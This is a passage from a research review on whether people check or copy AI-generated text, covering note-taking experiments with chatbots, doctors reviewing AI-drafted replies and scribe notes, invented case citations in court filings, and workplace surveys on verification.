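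Skipping may partly reflect ability, although Liu and colleagues treat it as an independent measure of persistence. Someone who has copied 11 answers has had less practice than someone who worked through 11 problems, so they may find the test problems harder. They may skip because they have learned less, even if they are just as willing to try.

### Asking for answers or asking for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, the 308 people in the AI group said how they had mainly used it.

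| Main use of the AI | People | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The decline was concentrated among people who asked for answers. They scored 11 points lower on the test than on the pretest, while those who asked for hints scored 5 points higher. The researchers didn't assign people to ask for answers or hints, and they caution that the difference isn't necessarily causal.

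The 37 people who never used the AI worked through the practice problems without help, just like the people who had no access, but they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for those without access. Having an unused sidebar is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups' scores on the three easy pretest problems didn't differ significantly. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated before they opened the sidebar.

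### From persistence to checking

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues studied effort in general, not whether people check AI answers. They gave the AI the correct solutions to the fraction problems, so copying an answer without checking it did no harm during practice.

Still, a loss of persistence could plausibly reduce checking later. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels like more effort. Checking a date in a textbook is unaided work. If a three-minute check felt like six minutes, the effect on the cost–benefit rule would be the same as that of a deadline that doubles the value of each minute, even for a student with a free afternoon.

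Researchers could find out by adapting the fuller test suggested for stress, replacing the mock interview with a period of AI help or unaided practice. They would also need to repeat the test days later. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so brief annoyance at losing it may have caused some of the skipping.

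## Copying chatbot text into notes

A student taking notes from a textbook chapter on the Corn Laws selects the points that matter and puts them into her own words. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) describe two benefits of taking notes this way. Selecting and rephrasing make her process the material, which helps her remember it (the encoding function), and the finished notes give her something to revise from (the storage function).

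If she pastes in a chatbot's paragraph instead, she does no rephrasing and little selecting, because the chatbot has already chosen which facts to include. Someone who copies from a textbook at least has to choose the sentences. Pasting only stores the text, so her notes will contain exactly what the chatbot wrote, including the wrong date for the repeal.

### Copy and paste before chatbots

Students pasted text into their notes long before chatbots existed. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* distinguishes generative note-taking, such as summarizing and paraphrasing, from verbatim copying. Generative notes take more effort, but researchers expect them to help memory because the student has to connect ideas and filter out irrelevant information.

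Research on photographing lecture materials gives some support to this view. Like pasting, photographing stores everything without any rephrasing. In *Take Notes, Not Photos*, Wong and Lim (2023) ran two experiments in which a total of 200 people learned from recorded lectures. In the first, people who took notes by hand recalled more than people who photographed the materials, even though everyone had the same chance to review just before the test.

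The results for pasting itself are less consistent. Bauer and Koedinger studied note-taking tools for online courses. LearnLab's *Note-Taking*, a page on their project, reports that students with a copy-paste tool appeared to forget more between an immediate test and a delayed one than students without the tool. This is weak evidence of harm, since the two groups scored about the same on each test.

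One possible remedy is to limit how much students can paste. Research with an electronic grid for notes had suggested that capping the words in each cell makes students paste more selectively and learn more. In a later experiment, Bauer and Koedinger compared typing and ordinary copy-paste with two new methods, a restricted copy-paste meant to increase attention and a menu meant to increase processing. The new methods didn't produce the expected learning gains, were less efficient and seemed more frustrating. This suggests that limits on pasting don't reliably improve learning, although the experiment didn't exactly replicate the grid research.

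Morgan, Brickell and Harper called ordinary copy and paste "a flawed cognitive tool" for learning and redesigned it to get students to summarize when they paste.

Pasted notes can be better to study from than written ones. In an experiment with 49 middle school students receiving special education, those who wrote their notes recalled more at first than those who pasted text from the internet, though neither group recalled much. A week later, after two chances to study their notes in class, the students who had pasted did better. Many of the written notes were hard to study from, for example because the handwriting was illegible. Pasting keeps the source's exact words, which helps when the source is right but also preserves a chatbot's errors.

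### Pupils with a chatbot and a notepad

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) tested 405 pupils aged 14–15 at seven schools in England and analysed the results of 344. The pupils studied two history texts, each just under 400 words, on apartheid in South Africa and the Cuban Missile Crisis. They had 10 to 15 minutes per text and didn't know they would be tested.

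Each pupil studied two texts, one of them with only a chatbot. For the other text, 184 pupils took notes without a chatbot, and 160 had both a chatbot and a notepad. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Three days later, the pupils answered 22 questions about each text from memory.

| Group | Activity | Literal facts (out of 20) | Comprehension (out of 12) | Free recall (out of 50) |
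| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 184 pupils | Chatbot only | 8.83 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| | Notes only | 10.80 | 4.89 | 5.36 |
| 160 pupils | Chatbot only | 8.95 | 3.80 | 4.32 |
| | Chatbot and notes | 9.68 | 4.11 | 4.20 |

Pupils clearly learned more from taking notes than from using the chatbot. Combining notes with the chatbot helped less. The gains in literal facts and comprehension were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.040 and 0.048), and free recall did not improve. No group read the text without notes or the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using the chatbot was better or worse than reading alone.

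However, among pupils who had tried the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. On average, they also rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text.

### How much the pupils copied

Pupils who had both a chatbot and a notepad ended up with about as many words in their notes as pupils who only took notes (104 and 101 on average), but many of those words came from the chatbot. Kreijkes and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing three-word sequences in each pupil's notes and the chatbot's replies.

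| Three-word overlap with the chatbot's replies | Pupils | Share of the 160 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 90% | 26 | 16% |
| More than 70%, up to 90% | 15 | 9% |
| 70% or less | 119 | 74% |

An overlap this high leaves little room for rephrasing. A 100-word note contains 98 three-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters three of them. A pupil could therefore change up to nine scattered words and stay above 70%, or up to three and stay above 90%. A pupil who pasted a reply and corrected three wrong dates would still be in the top row.

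The figures don't measure copying perfectly. The chatbot summarized the same text the pupils were reading, so notes copied from the text might also match a reply. This is unlikely to explain an overlap of more than 90%. Pupils in the bottom row may not have written their own notes either, since an overlap of 60% would also be heavy copying.

In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, only 13% of unhurried people with a chatbot pasted any of its text. People may feel freer to copy into notes, which nobody grades, than into an essay. But the participants and measures also differed.

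Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that copying may have made note-taking less effective. That could plausibly explain the small gain from combining the chatbot and notepad, but there are other possible explanations. Pupils who also had a notepad sent the chatbot fewer messages (6.0 on average, compared with 9.2 when they had only the chatbot) and had to divide their attention between the two. The researchers didn't assign anyone to copy, so even if heavy copiers had learned less, the reason might have been that they were less interested in history.

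Only six of the pupils' 4,929 messages to the chatbot questioned whether it could be trusted. Pupils could also have checked replies silently by rereading the text. But nearly half of the messages asked for more information or a deeper explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela, and a 400-word text often can't settle such questions. Three pupils gave the chatbot's errors as a reason for preferring to take notes as well.

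### AI notes during a lecture

Chen and colleagues tested how much of the note-taking an AI should do. Thirty University of Michigan students who said they had trouble taking notes watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes each, which they couldn't replay. For each video, the students could drag a different kind of AI text into their notes.

After each video, the students had a minute to tidy their notes before taking a test from memory. They could then open their notes and revise their answers.

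| AI text available | Score from memory | Score after opening notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured notes every minute or two | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| A short summary about every 15 seconds | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| A transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 |

Students did best with the short summaries, which they still had to choose from and arrange. The structured notes produced the lowest scores, although students liked them best. Opening the notes added between 1.4 and 1.8 points whichever AI text students had used, so having complete notes didn't make up for what they had failed to take in. One student couldn't remember where things were in the notes and felt "some sort of disconnection". But the students had only five minutes to revise their answers, and complete notes might be more useful to someone returning to them weeks later.

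With structured notes available, eight students used only the AI's text, and ten ignored it and wrote their own. Students' final notes averaged 301 words in this condition, compared with 170 with the summaries and 144 with the transcript. But the number of words they typed themselves didn't differ significantly (94, 87 and 110, respectively). On average, the AI's text added to the students' own notes, though for the eight it replaced them completely.

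Students edited 40% of the summaries they inserted but only 8% of the points they inserted from the structured notes. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its chat logs, where users questioned the AI less when it produced a finished piece of work. Students could have checked a point and left it unchanged, so the 8% doesn't measure how often they verified the text. It also doesn't show how many errors they would have missed, because the researchers had made sure beforehand that the summaries and structured notes matched the lecture.

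Some students did check the AI's notes, using the software's search box to test the AI's accuracy, sometimes on concepts they felt they already understood. One of them trusted the AI less after a search returned a disappointing result. This is good evidence that note-takers sometimes verify without being told to, but students typed only about one search for every two lectures, for any purpose. The search box also used an AI, so it could have repeated a mistake. A button beside each inserted note offered a better check by opening the matching part of the transcript, but the researchers don't list clicks on it among the behaviours they tracked.

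### When AI notes did no measurable harm

Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, found that more AI involvement didn't clearly reduce learning. In their third experiment, 32 people read six documents of about 500 words each and added three margin notes to each, using a different kind of note for each document. The kinds ranged from an AI summary of a passage the reader selected to a note the reader wrote without help. The four in between included an AI summary with blanks to fill in.

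Two hours later, the typical score was 4 out of 6 for the document with AI summaries and 5 for each of the others. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.054). Joshi and Vogel ran further experiments with a 24-hour gap and with harder documents, and again found no significant differences.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of the other two experiments. A sample of 32 could easily miss a modest effect, but the design may matter more. Even readers who got AI summaries had to choose the three passages, so they still did some of the selecting. Pupils who ask a chatbot for five key points from a whole text don't have to select anything. Both sets of results make sense if much of the benefit of note-taking comes from selecting, but nobody has tested selecting and rephrasing separately with a chatbot.

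### The same lesson with and without paste

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) discovered by accident how much it matters whether people can copy and paste. They taught Python, mostly to complete beginners, in a laboratory at a German university. Participants had 45 minutes to work through 24 short exercises, and about half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. During the experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting. Three weeks later, they repeated the experiment with pasting enabled. They analysed data from 107 people in the first round and 69 in the second.

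| People with the chatbot | Paste blocked | Paste enabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages per person | 4.45 | 7.71 |
| Messages asking for a solution | 42% | 64% |
| Messages asking for an explanation | 31% | 18% |
| User errors | 12% | 4% |

After adjustment for differences in background, people who could paste asked for about three more solutions each, but not more explanations. They made 42% of their solution requests without first trying the exercise. But pasting prevented some mistakes, because people who had to retype a question or solution sometimes made errors.

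People with the chatbot finished about 1.7 more exercises when they could paste. But for the same number of finished exercises, they answered about 1.4 fewer questions correctly on the final test. These effects roughly cancelled out, and overall scores didn't clearly differ. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that people covered more topics but understood each one less. Pasting solutions almost inevitably leads to some such result, because a pasted solution counts as a finished exercise whether or not the person learned from it. Similarly, a full page of notes is weaker evidence of study when the student could have pasted it.

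The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two rounds. But both rounds drew on the same pool of students, and those without the chatbot did about equally well in each, so a difference between the students in the two rounds probably doesn't explain the results.

The lesson also differs from history notes because the software ran each pasted solution when participants submitted it and immediately displayed the output and any error message. A student whose pasted paragraph dates the repeal of the Corn Laws to 1848 instead of 1846 gets no such automatic check.

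She may also overestimate how much she has learned. People with the chatbot rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their progress justified.

### From notes to essays

Text that people paste into notes doesn't always end up in their finished work. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 university students had up to ten minutes to learn how the internet or the power grid works, using either ChatGPT or Google. They could take notes in a separate file and keep it open while they spent up to ten more minutes writing an essay. They then repeated the task with the other topic and tool.

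Only four of the 40 essays were mostly copied from the notes, three written after using ChatGPT and one after using Google. This is reassuring about how students wrote their essays, but it doesn't show how much they had pasted into their notes, and a student could paste an entire reply, reword it for the essay and keep every error.

The researchers also ran the essays through Grammarly's plagiarism tool. The average overlap with existing sources was 12.7% after students used Google and 1.9% after they used ChatGPT. The tool looks for text that has already been published, and a chatbot's reply is usually newly generated, so a student could paste all of it and still get a low score. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that students copied less from ChatGPT.

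Two science teachers graded the essays and gave slightly higher marks for accuracy to those written after ChatGPT use (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6). Accuracy was the only one of seven criteria with a significant difference, and a test of all seven together wasn't significant, so the result may be due to chance. Still, copying from a chatbot doesn't necessarily make notes less accurate, and the alternative is often reading several websites in a hurry.

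### What happens to a pasted error

Suppose a student pastes a chatbot's paragraph with the wrong repeal date for a law into her notes in March and revises from them in May. The paragraph originally appeared below her question, perhaps with links to sources, but her notes may include neither the question nor the links. Chen and colleagues built software that kept a link from each AI note to the lecture transcript, but in an ordinary document the student has to record where the text came from herself.

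By May, the paragraph may look like something she wrote herself. People don't seem to make this mistake immediately. When Joshi and Vogel asked readers soon after each document how far the notes felt like their own, the typical rating was 24 out of 100 for AI summaries and 100 for notes they had written without help. But the software marked AI text with an icon and the readers had just made the notes, so their answers don't show what someone would remember about an unmarked paragraph two months later.

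If she forgets that the date came from a chatbot, she has less reason to check it. Under the cost–benefit rule, a three-minute check was worth 4.8 minutes to her when she put the chance of a wrong date at 10%. If she now thinks the date came from her textbook and puts the chance at 1%, the same check is worth about half a minute, so she will skip it. Rereading notes also reinforces memory of what they say, and this should happen even when the date is wrong.

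This sequence of events is plausible, but researchers have measured only parts of it.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| People copy chatbot text into their notes | Measured: a quarter of pupils had more than 70% overlap (Kreijkes and colleagues) |
| They leave it as it is | Measured, with accurate notes: students edited 8% of points from structured notes (Chen and colleagues) |
| The text loses its source | Likely in an ordinary document, but not measured |
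| People later take it for their own note | Not measured; they don't feel it is theirs at first (Joshi and Vogel) |
| They use the notes to answer questions | Measured, with accurate notes: scores rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points (Chen and colleagues) |
| A wrong statement ends up in a later answer | Not measured; Joshi and Vogel mention the risk of studying incorrect AI notes |

Rephrasing wouldn't necessarily keep the error out of a student's notes. A student who writes "Repeal came in 1848" has put more thought into the sentence than if she had pasted it, so she may remember the wrong date better. Her version is also harder to trace, because she can't find it by searching her old chats for the exact words. Rephrasing helps only if it leads her to notice that something is wrong, for example that the date doesn't fit the rest of her notes.

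### Deadlines, stress and motivation

None of these experiments with chatbots and notes varied the time limit, put some people under stress or planted errors in the AI's text. They can't show whether a deadline makes people paste more, or how often the AI's errors stay in their notes.

Lectures put some time pressure on note-takers, who have to keep up with the speaker. Chen and colleagues report that students used the AI to catch up on points they had missed when the lecture went fast. But every student watched at the same speed, so the study had no slower lecture for comparison.

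In Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, a smaller share of people pasted when they were hurried, even though pasting a paragraph takes seconds and rephrasing it takes minutes. A hurried student might also take no notes and just leave the chat open.

There is a little more evidence on motivation. In the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, 32 pupils preferred using only the chatbot to using it while taking notes. Fifteen of them said the chatbot did the work for them, and four said it was quicker. Pupils could move on from a text after ten of the 15 minutes, and on average they spent less time on it when they used only the chatbot.

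## Unchecked AI text in clinics, courts and offices

Apart from the pathologists who worked against a countdown, most people in the timed experiments were doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. Doctors, lawyers and office workers review AI text in jobs that were already busy, and a mistake can harm a patient or lose a case. Evidence from their work is more realistic than results from a puzzle with a 30-second limit, but it is harder to interpret because doctors aren't randomly assigned to crowded clinics.

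### Doctors reviewing AI replies to patients

Many US patients can message their doctor through an online portal, and at some health systems an AI drafts the reply for the doctor to edit and send. In 2025 Biro and colleagues ran a simulation to see how well doctors review such drafts, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to typical messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

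- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors in total. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, although more than a fifth had contained an error.

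Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed the error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that took any edit as evidence of checking would have assumed these doctors had checked the draft.

The doctors presumably knew the signs of ketoacidosis, so the child's case resembles the spacecraft simulation, where people overlooked evidence they had already opened. But Biro and colleagues' study had no group that wrote its own replies, so it can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. The researchers suggest automation bias, workload and burnout as possible reasons, and add that a run of good drafts may have made the doctors less attentive. They didn't vary the workload, so the study can't show whether busier doctors miss more.

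It also can't show how many errors reach real patients, because doctors can ignore the drafts in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found low use of the drafts, at 19.4%. An error in an unused draft harms nobody, though reading the draft still takes time.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. The researchers based this conclusion on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system. If they are right, the software saves time mainly for doctors who edit little, which gives busy doctors a reason to edit less.

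### How much clinicians edit AI notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. The software can record every change the doctor makes, so there is far more data on how doctors edit notes than on how they check them.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months of 2024. Among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

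The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong medicine dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

Editing is a poor measure of checking, however. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, yet they left only about 15% of notes unedited, so many of their edits must have been for style or preference. A physician can also read a correct note closely and change nothing. If edits were unrelated to errors, about 0.8% of notes (5.3% × 14.9%), or roughly 60 of the 7,545, would have had a serious error and no edits. The true number is probably lower, since physicians are more likely to leave a note unedited when it is correct. But Biro and colleagues' results suggest that some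 serious errors also remain in notes that physicians edit.

A few clinicians may hardly edit AI drafts. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes from 34,726 encounters at another California health system, counting changes in medical terms and their everyday equivalents. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to compare, 28 changed these terms heavily, 175 changed them moderately and four showed no change. Those four could still have corrected a number or a date, which this method would miss.

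In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, so in at least half of the 248 notes they removed nothing the AI had written. Most of those notes probably contained no false statements to remove. The additions show that clinicians noticed some omissions, but *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribe research, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognize what is missing.

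The review also provides evidence that checking is worth the trouble, citing research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation it describes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

### Do busy doctors edit less?

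The evidence from the largest of these studies, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), is suggestive but inconclusive. The study followed 1,868 physicians in a US health network as they gained access to an AI scribe. Physicians accepted about 80–90% of the AI's text without changes. Primary care physicians produced roughly four times as many AI notes a month as other specialists but accepted a similar share of the text.

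The number of AI notes is a poor measure of how rushed a physician is, so that result is weak evidence against an effect of load. A surgeon who rarely uses the scribe may have a fuller day than a family doctor who uses it for every patient. The acceptance rate also has the same weakness as a follow rate, since it covers only the notes that physicians kept, and they kept the AI's note in just 29% of sessions.

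Acceptance rose as physicians gained experience with the scribe. Aslim and colleagues think physicians learned to structure their consultations to get better notes from the AI. Physicians may also have read the notes less closely. Editing data can't separate these explanations, because both lead to fewer changes. The software lets physicians highlight a statement and see the matching part of the transcript, and a log of how often they did so would be much closer to a verification rate.

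Physicians using the scribe spent less time writing notes and took on five or six more appointments a month, so not all the time saved went into review. An employer who books more patients because notes take less time could use up the time needed for careful checking.

Emergency departments are a better place to study the effects of pressure. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted notes with the same clinicians' conventional notes in 14 departments. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it as they did a conventional note. The median difference in editing time was 0.17 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 minute less to 1.55 minutes more.

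So these clinicians didn't simply sign whatever the AI wrote, but that doesn't show that they checked it well. A doctor revising her own note knows what she meant to say, but she has to compare an AI draft with her memory of the patient, so the same editing time may result in a weaker check. Clinicians also chose when to use the scribe, and used it for only 8.6% of notes. They may have saved it for simpler patients or quieter shifts.

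None of these studies compared the same doctor's edits on busy and quiet days. Hospitals already hold the appointment times and edit logs, so this comparison would be fairly easy to make. It would be more informative if reviewers also checked a sample of the signed notes against the recordings, to see whether more errors remained in notes from busy days.

### How invented cases reach a court

Legal citations follow a standard format. For example, "322 Neb. 892" refers to page 892 of volume 322 of the Nebraska Reports. A chatbot can easily reproduce the format, but the volume and page numbers are hard to guess because they are arbitrary.

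Typically, someone asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument, and it gives a plausible name, citation and summary. The person pastes these into a brief (a written argument to the court) without looking up the case, and a lawyer signs and files it. The opposing lawyer or the judge searches for the case and cannot find it.

Invented cases can also come from tools that seem safer than a chatbot, including web search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research systems, which retrieve real documents before they answer. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who relied on a nonexistent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search.

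The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of these cases. It held 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. The count is therefore not a reliable measure of checking, because if chatbots invent fewer citations, fewer will reach court even if lawyers check them no more often than before.

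### What lawyers say went wrong

The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research told the court he hadn't realized that ChatGPT could invent cases. Such ignorance was a more believable excuse in 2023 than it would be now.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in December 2026. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain how the citations had got there, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court didn't determine where they came from. It removed them and the related arguments from the brief and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, since lawyers must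 verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

Two High Court judges called the British prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". None of the reported explanations in the three cases includes deadlines, workload or illness. The lawyers may still have been short of time, but these rulings don't directly support the idea that pressure caused the failure.

Even if every sanctioned lawyer mentioned a deadline, their explanations would be weak evidence that time pressure leads lawyers to skip checks. A lawyer facing sanctions has an incentive to give the most forgivable explanation, and may not know why she skipped a check. Suppose 80 of 100 sanctioned lawyers truthfully said they had been working against a deadline. If 80% of all lawyers were also working against deadlines when they filed, the sanctioned lawyers would have been no more likely to face one than their colleagues.

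The database can't supply that comparison, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. A lawyer who pasted in ten citations unread doesn't appear if all of them were real, and neither does one who caught a fake at midnight before filing. The count also depends on which courts publish their decisions. When the database held 1,600 cases, 1,116 were from the US, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and Charlotin says his US coverage is strong partly because court information is more accessible there. The rulings illustrate unchecked AI text well, but they can't be used to measure what causes it.

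### What office workers say stops them

The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey mentioned earlier (Lee et al., 2025) covered ordinary work as well as failures. Its 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them.

Lee and colleagues also counted activities such as improving a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email, so their figure isn't a verification rate. In their written answers, 114 people (36%) described comparing the AI's output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 (7%) described checking the sources it cited. People also explained what kept them from thinking critically.

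| What stopped them | People who mentioned it | Share of the 319 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | 26% |
| They found it hard to improve the answer | 72 | 23% |
| They couldn't easily inspect the answer | 58 | 18% |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 | 17% |
| They lacked time | 44 | 14% |
| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 | 4% |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 | 3% |

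Most of these reasons fit the cost–benefit rule. People who trust the AI think an error is unlikely, those with a trivial task think an error would do little damage, and those who can't inspect the answer doubt that checking would reveal one. Lack of time, which makes checking a greater burden, ranks fifth in the table, well behind trust.

The ranking is only a rough guide because the researchers drew the reasons from free-text answers. The 44 people brought up time themselves, and others may have been just as rushed without mentioning it. A worker with many tasks may also call one trivial because she has no time for it. And people who never thought of checking can't easily report why they didn't.

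Some workers, though, are clearly under pressure. The participant who had little "room to ponder over the result" was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. A preference for less work is therefore a less likely explanation than it first appeared.

In Lee and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of confidence in the AI on a particular task, measured on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. People who were more confident that they could do the task themselves, or evaluate the AI's output, reported more critical thinking. General trust in AI had no clear association with it once the model included these task-specific ratings. Like the surveys of stressed students, this one relies on self-reports and can't establish cause and effect.

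The smallest group that Lee and colleagues identified, people who thought checking was someone else's job, may matter more than its size suggests. One of them wrote marketing text with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. This is sensible if that part of the team knows nobody has checked the text, but if they assume the writer has already read it carefully, it may go out unchecked.

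The survey didn't compare busy weeks with quiet ones, so it can't show whether people check less under a heavier load. Companies could find out by measuring how long employees spend reviewing AI drafts, and how many errors they correct, as their queue grows.

### Who pays for an error, and when

The three settings differ in who bears the cost of a missed error and how soon anyone finds it.

| Setting | Who pays | How and when the error usually comes to light |
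| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | Mainly the patient | When the patient gets worse or another clinician reads the note, which could take hours or years, if it happens at all |
| Court | The opponent and the court, then the lawyer and client | When the opponent or judge looks up the case, often before a decision |
| Office | A colleague, the customer or the employer | When someone uses the work and notices a problem, if anyone does |

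The cost–benefit rule for checking includes only the losses a person takes into account. Suppose a clinical note has a 5% chance of a serious error, and a 4.5-minute check would catch it 80% of the time. The check is worthwhile if the error would be worse than losing about 112 minutes (4.5 / (0.05 × 0.8)). A wrong dose could easily harm the patient far more than that. But a doctor who never hears about the error may lose nothing, so she would skip the check if she considered only her own time. Most doctors care about their patients, but a harm they rarely see is easier to underestimate when the waiting room is full.

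Some evidence suggests that being answerable for errors makes people more careful. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes involved more complex reasoning and faced more billing and legal scrutiny said they put more effort into correcting them. In Lee and colleagues' survey, a pharmacist double-checked documents for a professional review because a mistake could lead to suspension.

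Some lawyers file cases invented by AI, even though their incentives should make them the most careful users. Their opponents have a strong motive to find mistakes, anyone can look up a citation in minutes, and courts penalize the lawyer by name. Invented cases also harm people who had no say in using them. In January 2026, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

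Courts may look worse than they are because an invented case is easy to expose and leads to a public ruling. A false sentence in a medical record may go unnoticed. In the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the AI scribe's recordings and transcripts were available for only 30 days, so a doctor who found a puzzling diagnosis in the notes at a patient's next annual check-up could not compare it with what the patient had said.

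## What makes people check more

A useful intervention leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without also accepting fewer right ones, so general distrust of chatbots isn't enough. It also has to work when time is short, such as when a student has an hour left before her exam.

Bonuses with feedback met the first condition in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but nobody pays a student for accurate revision notes or tells her which dates are wrong. Giving people the chatbot later or preventing them from pasting text changes how they work but doesn't help them test an answer. Other measures apply when the student is deciding whether to use an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides these into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is.

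### Giving a reason for each decision

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether students judge AI suggestions better when they have to explain their decisions. Students on a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the researchers had the model put a different flaw in each of the others: a made-up theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion without giving a reason, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason.

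Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), though this difference could be due to chance. Requiring reasons therefore meets the first condition. Making students decide on each suggestion separately wasn't enough without requiring reasons. Of the students who did only that, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32% in another group that could accept everything with a single choice.

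Few of the written reasons described a check, however. Among students who rejected the made-up theory, 24 said it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 raised the possibility that it was false. A student who rejects a false theory because it doesn't fit her argument may well accept a false one that does. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often gave little justification, such as "worth adding".

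Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions and those who wrote none took 121, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Students who wrote reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion each, so avoiding one flawed suggestion took roughly three extra minutes. Half the suggestions were flawed. If only one in ten had been, with the same effect per flawed suggestion, avoiding one would have taken about 15 minutes.

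Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time may have helped, or that asking for reasons may have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the result, since it should also have made students reject more of the sound suggestions.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

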